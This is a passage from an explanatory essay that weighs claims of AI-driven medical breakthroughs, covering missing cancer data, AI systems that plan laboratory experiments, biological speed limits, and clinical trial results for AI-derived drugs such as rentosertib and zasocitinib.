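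People disagree about how far mathematical ability will carry over to other work. Yudkowsky regards the Riemann proof as a long-expected warning that dangerously capable AI is near. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### There is no Cancer Data Bank

Many predictions of sudden cures are weakest where they move from AlphaFold to cancer. Amodei recently wrote on X that people now find talk of AI curing cancer more clichéd than inspiring, and that most think it deceptive. Transformer quotes him and argues that cancer has none of the things that made AlphaFold possible.

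Cancer is over 200 diseases, and a cure might be a small molecule, a vaccine or a therapy made of living cells, so the target is vague. The most important test of a treatment is whether patients live longer, which can take years to find out. There is also "no Cancer Data Bank". A biopsy shows some of a tumour's cells at one moment. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't follow the same cell as it evolves. They can watch cells grow in a dish, but a dish has no immune system and no other organs for the cancer to invade.

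The phrase is slightly too strong, because large cancer archives exist. The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American project that began in 2006, analysed samples from more than 11,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. But it sampled most tumours only once, usually before treatment. The Protein Data Bank contains the right answer, a measured shape, for every protein in it, whereas no archive records which treatment would have cured each cancer patient, because a patient who received one drug can't go back and try another.

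Old laboratory records can fill only some of the gaps. Scientists collected them for other purposes, often on paper or in obscure formats, and may never have written down the details that now matter. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus adds that many drugs probably fail in trials because they help only some patients, and researchers don't understand biology well enough to predict which patients those are. A model trained on such a trial would learn that the drug failed, when the useful finding was that it worked for one patient in six.

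The best reply is that the Protein Data Bank didn't exist in 1970 either, and people built it slowly and by hand. AI could plan the collection of the missing data much better by working out which measurements would be most informative, keeping them in one standard format and directing many laboratories at once. On a smaller scale, some biotechnology companies already run large numbers of experiments specifically to produce training data. A better model might also need fewer examples. On this view, biology's lack of such a data bank in 2026 needn't be a permanent obstacle.

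This reply is strongest where results come quickly. Researchers can expose thousands of tumour samples to thousands of drugs and measure the response within days. After two or three months of treatment, doctors can often see on a scan whether a tumour has shrunk. For diseases caused by one faulty gene, such as sickle cell disease, the target is also fairly clear. AI could plausibly bring rapid advances in these areas without first needing a complete record of human biology.

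It is much weaker for slow outcomes. Suppose an AI system designs the ideal cancer archive in 2028, and hospitals immediately enrol 100,000 patients and follow each of them for five years. The full results would arrive in 2033. Enrolling a million patients would make the archive ten times larger, but the results wouldn't arrive any sooner. A treatment based on them would then have to go through its own trials, which leaves very little time before the end of 2036, when Amodei expects cancer to be a relic of the past.

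An early sign that reliably predicts survival, such as a substance in the blood, could shorten the wait. AI might find good candidates in data that hospitals already have. But to show that a sign is reliable, researchers need to know which patients lived longer, and for new kinds of treatment that information has to come from trials running at today's speed.

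## AI systems that plan laboratory experiments

Better data about disease has to come from experiments, and Amodei assumes that AI will plan them at least as well as a leading scientist. Several companies and research groups have built systems that try to do this. Some of the systems' ideas have worked on cells in a dish or molecules in a test tube, but none described here has yet become a treatment.

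### Who does what in the laboratory

Laboratory research is a loop of hypothesis, design, experiment, measurement and revision. Suppose a biologist suspects that a drug kills leukaemia cells. She chooses the doses, applies the drug to several types of leukaemia cell and to some non-cancerous cells for comparison, and counts the survivors three days later. If only one type of leukaemia cell has died, her next hypothesis will be about what makes that type different. AI can suggest hypotheses, design experiments and revise the hypotheses based on the results, but it needs people or robots to run the experiments and take the measurements.

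A computer can also do the testing when the subject is mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as "slow, costly, and partially informative", and the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

In the five cases described here, people chose the question and AI systems did part of the work of answering it. Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, built by the non-profit FutureHouse, suggest drugs for particular diseases. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory belonging to the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Anthropic has used its Claude models to design proteins and to search DNA databases for unknown enzymes.

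| | Ideas | Choice of what to test | Laboratory work | Next step after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | AI | AI ranks, people select | People | People |
| Robin | AI | AI, with guidance from experts | People | AI |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | AI | AI | Robots | AI |
| Claude, protein design | AI, following a protocol written by people | AI | Outside companies | Not part of the test |
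| Claude, enzyme search | AI | Mostly AI | People | People and AI |

### New uses for old drugs

Co-Scientist consists of several AI agents. Some propose hypotheses, and others look for flaws in them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs and rates them the way chess players are rated, and another agent tries to improve the winners. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the ratings of its best hypotheses rose the longer it worked.

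Co-Scientist rates its hypotheses in its own tournaments, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a better hypothesis. In a small check, experts ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 biomedical problems. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

The laboratory tests are more informative. In the first, the system searched approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its top 30 suggestions, and three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. But there was already some evidence for those three. One of them, binimetinib, had already been tested in a Phase 2 trial, where it did little for patients with advanced leukaemia.

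Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. The experts picked three, and one of them, a compound called KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration that halved growth in each type of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed to halve growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
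| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

The first row is the encouraging one because a dose that harms those leukaemia cells could largely spare the comparison cells. In the last two rows, KIRA6 harmed the comparison cells more than the cancer. The idea was only partly new, since scientists had already linked the protein that KIRA6 blocks to this leukaemia. KIRA6 is also a research chemical rather than an approved medicine, so it lacks the main advantage of an old drug, a known safety record.

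The system also proposed seven drug combinations. In two of them, the drugs worked better together than separately in both leukaemia cell types tested. The researchers repeated these experiments three times, but repeats within one project are weaker evidence than replication by another laboratory.

For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts again chose three of the system's suggestions. Drugs based on two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small clumps of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. One was vorinostat, already approved to treat a type of cancer. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 91 per cent reduction for vorinostat, but that figure refers to changes in how the cells package their DNA, not to scarring.

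The most striking result was about how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Biologists had discovered that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses, but they hadn't yet published this when they put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same explanation first after two days. This is good evidence that the system can reason its way to something true and unpublished, but weaker evidence about how much time AI saves, because the biologists already knew that the question had an interesting answer and had done the experiments to confirm it.

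*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) fairly describes what such evidence supports: the system produced candidates that "received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". In vitro means outside a living body.

Robin automates more of the research cycle, because it also analyses the results and proposes the next experiment. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do so, which people then tested in the laboratory. A drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK did well. Robin then suggested another ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil, which made the cells clear more debris.

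Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration, so the choice of drug is newer than the approach. Japan has already approved ripasudil for glaucoma, according to laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*, which should make early safety testing easier. Doctors would still have to show that it reaches the right cells at the back of the eye and preserves sight, in a disease that usually takes years to progress.

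### A loop without human hands

OpenAI and Ginkgo came closest to automating the whole experimental loop. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, and robots combined them, incubated them and measured the results. GPT-5 then used the measurements to choose the next mixtures. They aimed to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a method that takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a tube.

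An autonomous lab driven by GPT-5 cut the cost per gram of protein by 40 per cent compared with the best previous method, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. R&D World reported that the lab brought the cost down to $422 a gram and ran 36,000 reactions in six months. That is nearly 200 reactions a day, far more than a scientist could run by hand.

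The task suited a machine unusually well because nobody had to wait for cells to grow, and the protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the result. GPT-5 found a better recipe for an existing process, which is useful but doesn't show that an AI system could work out what causes a disease. The recipe might work less well for other proteins. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Ginkgo announced the result, but according to ManufacturingTomorrow, the company put the improved mixture on sale, so other laboratories can test it.

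OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. That is plausible when a round of experiments takes hours, but much less so when each round has to wait for animals to fall ill.

### Proteins made to stick to a target

Many modern medicines are proteins that attach to one specific molecule in the body, called the target. Designing such a protein, called a binder, used to take much trial and error. Specialised AI programs now do much of the design, but experts still have to choose the programs, run them in the right order and pick the best results. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested whether Claude could take over that work. People at Anthropic wrote general instructions for a design project but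 did not tell the models where on each target a binder should attach or what it should look like.

The models designed binders for 15 targets, and two outside companies made and tested them. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. One of the companies, Adaptyv Bio, received anonymised designs and measured binding in duplicate. This makes the result more convincing than most company announcements, even though Anthropic set the test.

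About 27 per cent of the protein binders designed by Claude Mythos Preview worked, and 23 per cent of those designed by Claude Opus 4.8, when each model handled all the targets in one session (pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*). A newer model, Mythos 5.1, reached nearly 50 per cent on 12 targets, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15 per cent. The sets of targets differed, so the improvement between models may be smaller than it looks. In many cases the designs did better than entries in earlier human competitions, but those competitors had only the tools of the time.

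A higher success rate saves little time when a laboratory can test many designs at once. Suppose one design in eight works, each independently of the others, and a laboratory tests 20 at once. It has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one binder in the first round. Raising the rate to one in two makes success almost certain and lets the laboratory order far fewer designs, but the round takes just as long. Anthropic says that the computer work generally takes days and often weeks, and that the laboratory tests still take weeks. If design takes two weeks and testing takes four, instant design would make the whole process 1.5 times as fast.

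The proteins themselves are new, but a binder is only the start of a drug. It must also do something useful when it attaches, survive in the blood long enough to reach its target, and avoid provoking a dangerous immune reaction.

### An enzyme with two discoverers

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein.

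The enzyme system resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. According to the company, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the rest of the system (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). People did all the laboratory experiments. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026).

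Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. He said he had first found these enzymes in 2022, and that his group had identified the RNA molecules that go with them more than a year before the announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he also said the group had used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He called the announced discovery "essentially the same finding" in an email quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

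Mestre's team had also shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider says that this included unpublished drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see those conversations.

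If Anthropic is right, Claude made the discovery independently in a search that took less than a day. That would still be impressive, although people had made the discovery first without publishing it. If Mestre's fear is justified, the model may have recognised something from its training data, and the case is very poor evidence that AI can make discoveries. Outsiders can't tell which is true from what the two sides have published. An independent check of the training data could help, and so could running the same search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts.

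Nobody yet knows what ART can do, and the authorship dispute doesn't affect that question. Anthropic's first experiments suggest it might be programmable, as CRISPR is, and Amodei told the UN Security Council that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". The geneticist Aaron Engelhart told Scripps News that the results are interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in the 1990s, when Mojica had seen the repeats but didn't know what they were for. Biologists have much better tools than he did, so the next steps should go faster, though ART may prove useless for medicine.

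### Good advice and unskilled hands

When people do the laboratory work, AI's contribution also depends on how well they can follow its advice. The best direct test is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks from virus research and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI chatbots.

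About 5 per cent of the group with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The chatbot group did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

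AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and the trial gives reason not to judge practical ability from such tests. A model can explain how to handle a cell culture without giving anyone the manual skill to do it. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on its main measure.

The trial also provides little evidence about experts, on whom Amodei's argument depends. A novice's main problem may be contaminating samples, whereas an expert can avoid that and may gain much more from better ideas about what to test. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The trial also didn't test robots, which don't need to learn manual skills such as pipetting.

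### Cells that divide once a day

Better models and skilled lab work don't make living things grow faster. McCarty notes that human cells divide only about once a day, compared with every 20 minutes for *E. coli*. If a researcher has edited one cell and needs about a million copies for an experiment, the cell line must double 20 times, because 2^20 is just over a million. That takes less than seven hours for *E. coli* but nearly three weeks for human cells.

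Researchers can sometimes start with thousands of edited cells instead of one, which saves about ten doublings. Animal experiments are harder to speed up. Laboratory mice usually live two to three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long, unless researchers can measure an earlier sign of ageing in place of death. In people, Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

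Money also limits experiments. McCarty wrote in 2024 that making DNA to order cost about ten cents a letter, down from about $20 in 2000, but that the price had stopped falling around 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which would cost about $300. If an AI system designed 10,000 such proteins in an afternoon, the DNA alone would cost about $3 million. A rich company could pay that, and AI might help invent a cheaper way to make DNA, but no amount of money would make an ordinary human cell divide every 20 minutes.

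McCarty doubted that laboratories would automate many more experiments soon, because even common ones often give different results when repeated, and someone has to find out why. Ginkgo's robots have since run one standard type of reaction thousands of times. In Rodriques's laboratory, the problem was a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket, which nobody had thought to measure. The robots' work doesn't show that a machine would have detected the leak.

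### Replacing cells with a simulation

If a computer could simulate a cell accurately, researchers could do many of these experiments without waiting for anything to grow. McCarty considers this "virtual cell" one of biology's biggest ambitions and hopes to see one in his lifetime, but he thinks biologists must first collect far more data from real cells. The effect of removing even one gene can be hard to predict. When scientists removed a gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40 per cent died soon after birth, while the rest survived and appeared normal.

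Developers have trained large AI models on the gene activity of millions of single cells, hoping to predict what happens when a gene is switched on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. One test used data from leukaemia cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models could learn from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other half.

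The competing method simply added the two genes' individual effects. If raising gene A increases the activity of a third gene by three units and raising gene B increases it by two, the method predicts an increase of five for the pair. None of the seven models did better. Since addition can't predict unexpected effects of combining two genes, the models were failing at the task biologists would need a simulation for.

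Defenders of the models replied that the scoring was partly to blame. Changing one gene leaves most others almost unaffected, so a method that predicts the same average response every time makes only small errors, even though its predictions contain no information about that particular gene. Miller and colleagues (2025) argued in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that deep-learning models beat the average on measures designed to reward informative predictions. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, has also reported beating simple baselines with a model called State. It trained State on data from more than 100 million cells that scientists had deliberately disturbed.

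These replies make it too early to dismiss the approach, and State suggests that the models may improve as laboratories collect more of the right data. But a model meant to replace an experiment has to do much more than beat an uninformative average. A biologist who relied on it would still have to test its predictions in real cells, which would take as long as it does now.

Even a moderately good model could be very useful for choosing which experiments to run. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form almost 200 million possible pairs, far more than any laboratory can test. If a model picked out 1,000 pairs that were ten times as likely as average to matter, scientists would learn much more from the same number of experiments.

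## Drugs designed with AI, and how they fare in patients

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Each had already worked in cells and usually in animals, so success in a laboratory is weak evidence that a drug will help patients. If AI could raise the success rate, companies would get more medicines from the same number of trials. A few dozen AI-derived drugs have now gone far enough to give a first idea of whether it does.

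### Three ways for a drug to fail

Some drugs fail because the molecule dissolves badly or the liver destroys it before it reaches the diseased organ. Others are unsafe, often because they attach to proteins besides the intended one. A drug can also block the intended protein without causing harm and still not help patients, because that protein wasn't driving the disease. Choosing the wrong target is an especially expensive mistake. Companies often discover it only in Phase 2, years after they chose the target, as Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) point out in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

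Sun and colleagues estimated in a 2022 review, *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?*, that 40 to 50 per cent of failures happen because the drug doesn't work well enough. They attributed about 30 per cent to toxicity, 10 to 15 per cent to poor molecules, and the rest to commercial reasons and bad planning. A drug may not work well enough because of a wrong dose or badly chosen patients as well as a wrong target, so nobody knows exactly how many failures a better choice of target would prevent.

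AI has made the most progress on molecules, which account for the fewest of these scientific failures. Transformer argues that molecular problems are the easiest for AI and the furthest removed from the diseases most people get, such as heart disease, Alzheimer's and most cancers, which have no single molecular cause.

### How the odds multiply

A drug has to pass every phase, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each phase. The first column of figures below shows typical success rates for 2011 to 2020, as calculated by the American industry group BIO. The other columns show what happens if AI raises the Phase 1 rate to 88 per cent, doubles the Phase 2 rate, or does both.

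| | Usual rate | Better Phase 1 | Better Phase 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 88% | 52% | 88% |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 29% | 58% | 58% |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Approval after Phase 3 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Whole path | 8% | 13% | 16% | 27% |

Phase 2 has the most room for improvement. If every drug passed Phase 2, 27 per cent would reach the market, compared with 15 per cent if every drug passed Phase 1.

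The multiplication assumes that a change in one phase doesn't affect the others, so it may overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose chemists would once have abandoned a drug in Phase 1 because it harmed the liver, but AI now finds a version that doesn't. If the drug acts on the wrong target, it will fail in Phase 2 instead, after the company has spent more money on it.

### What the first counts show

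Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results for AI-derived drugs up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, or 88 per cent. Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, four succeeded. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, has acknowledged that AI-discovered drugs fail in Phase 2 about as often as others, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

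A sample of ten is too small to settle much. By the usual statistical standard, four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, so AI might have halved the normal rate or more than doubled it. Later results haven't helped much. Insilico's rentosertib had an encouraging Phase 2 trial in 2025, but the company Recursion dropped REC-994, an old compound that its AI had matched to a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after disappointing longer-term results. Adding these as one success and one failure gives five out of 12. This count isn't complete, but a complete one would probably still be small.

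The Phase 1 figure is well above the usual rate. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but selection might. "Success" in Phase 1 mostly means that the company went on to Phase 2, and a small company with one drug and impatient investors has a strong incentive to do so. A large company with dozens of drugs may drop a safe one because the market looks too small. Some of the AI-derived drugs were also old compounds with a known safety record, or aimed at targets that other drugs had already shown to be fairly safe. There is also no agreed definition of an AI-derived drug, and the label covers everything from a new use for an old pill to a molecule that software designed from scratch.

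### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is the best-documented drug for which AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue. Untreated patients typically live two to three years after diagnosis. The two main approved drugs slow the scarring but can't reverse it.

Insilico's software searched for a target using measurements from patients' lung tissue, maps of how genes interact, and text from papers, trials and grant applications. People limited the search to certain enzymes that a small molecule could block, and set it to favour new targets. The software ranked an enzyme called TNIK first.

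The software picked TNIK out of a large number of possibilities, and nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. But Ren and colleagues cite earlier research connecting it with five signalling pathways that drive fibrosis. Zuojun Xu, who leads the Phase 3 trial, therefore went too far in saying, in an announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026), that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis".

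Insilico checked its method by training it on data from before a certain date and seeing whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued. This tests whether the software can anticipate the industry's choices, but most of the industry's targets fail, so it is a poor test of whether the software can find targets that work.

A second program then designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape other researchers had already measured. The first molecules bound tightly to the enzyme but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design and laboratory testing led to rentosertib. It blocks TNIK more strongly than it blocks any other enzyme the team tested, but it also blocks several others involved in fibrosis. Even a clear benefit in patients therefore wouldn't prove that TNIK was the right target.

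The work took about 18 months from the start of the target search to a candidate ready for the final safety tests before human trials. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the company's average as 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry.

In the Phase 2a trial, a small early form of Phase 2, 71 Chinese patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. The averages for the placebo group and the group on the highest once-daily dose were as follows.

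| | Patients | Change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml | 3 patients |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml | 7 patients |

The groups differ by about 119 millilitres. Combining the two intervals gives a rough range from 11 millilitres in favour of the placebo to nearly 250 in favour of the drug. The result is promising, but chance could still explain it. The company also tested three doses, and one of three small groups can easily do well by luck, although results tended to improve at higher doses, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The drug's advantage was about a quarter smaller in the published paper than in the first announcement, where the placebo group had lost 62.3 millilitres, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory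 health improvements*.

The dose with the best lung results also had the most serious adverse events, though with groups this small, that could also be chance. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment.

The phase 3 trial should settle much of this. The first patients received rentosertib in September 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a trial of 320 patients who take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines over the year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. All 47 hospitals in the trial are in China, so regulators elsewhere may want more evidence.

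Xu expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030. Insilico named its candidate early in 2021, so the search for a target must have begun around 2019. The whole process would then take 10 or 11 years, about as long as for a conventional drug, even though AI probably saved one to two and a half years at the beginning.

### A proven target and a personal vaccine

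Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further ahead. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, but much of the computing used older methods. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs use the laws of physics to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein. Chemists then made and tested the best candidates. The Japanese company Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion.

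The software didn't have to find zasocitinib's target, a protein called TYK2. Sotyktu, a pill that American regulators approved in 2022, blocks the same protein. In the direct comparison, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. That is a large improvement for patients, and good evidence that computing can produce a better molecule once somebody has shown that the target works. It is much weaker evidence of what computing can do for diseases without a proven target.

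Moderna and Merck's cancer vaccine, intismeran, which depends on software in a different way, met its goal in a Phase 3 trial in August 2026. It is made separately for each patient. A laboratory reads the DNA of the patient's tumour, and an algorithm chooses up to 34 mutations that the immune system is likely to recognise. Moderna then makes a strand of mRNA with instructions for those mutations, to train immune cells to attack cells that have them.

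The trial enrolled 1,137 people who had just had surgery for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two thirds received the vaccine with Merck's immunotherapy Keytruda, and the rest received Keytruda alone. RTTNews' *Merck, Moderna Personalized MRNA Caner Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk* (2026) reports that after two years 82.2 per cent of the vaccinated group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 70.0 per cent of the others. For every eight people vaccinated, roughly one more was alive and cancer-free. The trial hasn't yet shown whether vaccinated patients live longer.

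Some investors had hoped for more. Moderna's shares fell by 17 per cent, and one analyst said melanoma "was supposed to be the best case", according to KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*. The trial can't show how much the algorithm contributed, because nobody received a vaccine with mutations chosen another way.

Even so, this trial may matter more for the argument about AI than rentosertib does. Each of the roughly 750 vaccinated patients received a vaccine designed for them alone. If regulators approve the treatment, they will in effect approve a procedure for designing vaccines, and the next patient's vaccine won't need its own trial. Regulators could in principle treat other designed medicines the same way, which would support premise 4. But Moderna and Merck still have to show separately that the procedure works in other cancers, and Business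 Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma* reports nine Phase 2 and 3 trials in their programme.

### Still waiting for an approval

As of early November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug from a company founded to discover drugs with AI, according to Mint. Zasocitinib will probably be the first to come close, although Nimbus, the company it came from, doesn't fully fit that description. Takeda expects the FDA to decide on zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027. Moderna hopes to launch its vaccine later that year.

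A looser definition would include baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Early in 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to look for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and picked out baricitinib. Trials showed that it saved lives, and the FDA approved the new use in May 2022. The process took little more than two years, partly because the drug's safety record was already known, a huge number of patients had the disease, and Covid-19 runs its course in weeks.

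### The drug company leaders' case

In November 2026 several heads of drug companies dismissed the promise of quick cures in an article carried by Mint. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, had heard a technology executive say that AI would cure 90 per cent of human disease within seven years, and called this "complete BS". He said that Vertex had asked roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. George Yancopoulos, Regeneron's chief scientist, didn't believe AI would cut drug development from 15 years to five.

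None of these executives rejects AI altogether. Leiden finds it useful as a scientist's assistant. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, called talk of curing cancer "a little bit of a jump", but his company is paying the AI company Insitro $40 million up front to look for heart and weight-loss drugs. Bayer used AI to search 100 million patient records in days for the diseases best suited to its gene-editing technology. The executives argue that too much about human biology is still unknown, and that analysing existing data can't supply the missing knowledge.

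Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey traces about a quarter of middle- and late-stage failures to drugs acting on something other than their target, which current AI models predict poorly. He thinks investors are funding the problems that are easiest to solve rather than the most important ones.

Leiden has seen more attempts than almost anyone, but his example is hard to interpret without knowing how far the 50 companies got. If each had taken one candidate through trials, with the usual 8 per cent chance of success, about four should have worked. The chance of none working would have been under 2 per cent, so that result would be strong evidence against the software. But most of the companies presumably never got close to a trial. In that case they failed in the laboratory, and Vertex's compounds may have had as much to do with the failure as the software did.

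### Have they tested the right kind of AI?

Supporters of Amodei's argument can reply that the 50 companies were selling narrow tools. A program that searches a list of 10,000 compounds can't check whether the target is right, whereas Amodei has in mind a system that does a biologist's whole job. Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, puts this view well in *Hard Drugs*, a podcast with Dattani. He suggests that the world might have hundreds of millions of AI agents instead of hundreds of thousands of working scientists, and that people could ask them for the smallest set of experiments that would show how to prevent illness.

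This reply is fair, because the failure of a narrow tool is weak evidence about a general one. But it also means that the optimists can't claim much support from existing AI drugs and could dismiss any future failure by saying the AI wasn't good enough yet. The clearest test would be the Phase 2 success rate of drugs aimed at new targets chosen by general AI systems. Rentosertib took about five years from the start of the target search to its first Phase 2 results. At that pace, a target chosen today would produce results in late 2031.

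Genetic evidence gives good reason to think that better analysis could improve the choice of targets. Some people are born with a gene variant that weakens a particular protein, much as a drug would. If they rarely get a certain disease, the protein is probably a good target for treating it. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed, which would raise the usual 8 per cent success rate to about 21 per cent. AI could search for such clues in far more genetic and medical records than people can read, but it can't find a protective variant in people whose DNA hasn't been sequenced.

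### Bottlenecks beyond discovery

Trefethen also describes a view he thinks is more common among drug developers, that the main bottlenecks come after discovery: side effects and toxicity, the expense of trials, difficulty manufacturing new kinds of treatment, and health systems that don't get drugs to everyone who needs them. He has some sympathy with both views. He is hopeful about AI finding new uses for old drugs, partly because companies already know how to make simple pills very cheaply. He worries more about whether gene editing or antibodies would reach everyone.

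Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025) that the world economy is too small to support the technology that radically longer lives would require. They think AI would do more for health by automating the wider economy than by designing drugs. That could be right about lifespans beyond 120, but it is less persuasive about ordinary diseases, for which a single cheap pill can make a large difference.

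Thinking can sometimes overcome even the later bottlenecks, as one of Saloni Dattani's examples in the same podcast shows. In the 1990s researchers tested the drug xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease. It did little for patients' memory but unexpectedly reduced their hallucinations. It also made many of them vomit, because it acted on the gut as well as the brain, and its developers shelved it. Other scientists later combined it with trospium, which blocks the same effect outside the brain, and American regulators approved the pair for schizophrenia in 2024. Trospium was already an old drug, so a capable AI might have suggested the combination many years earlier.

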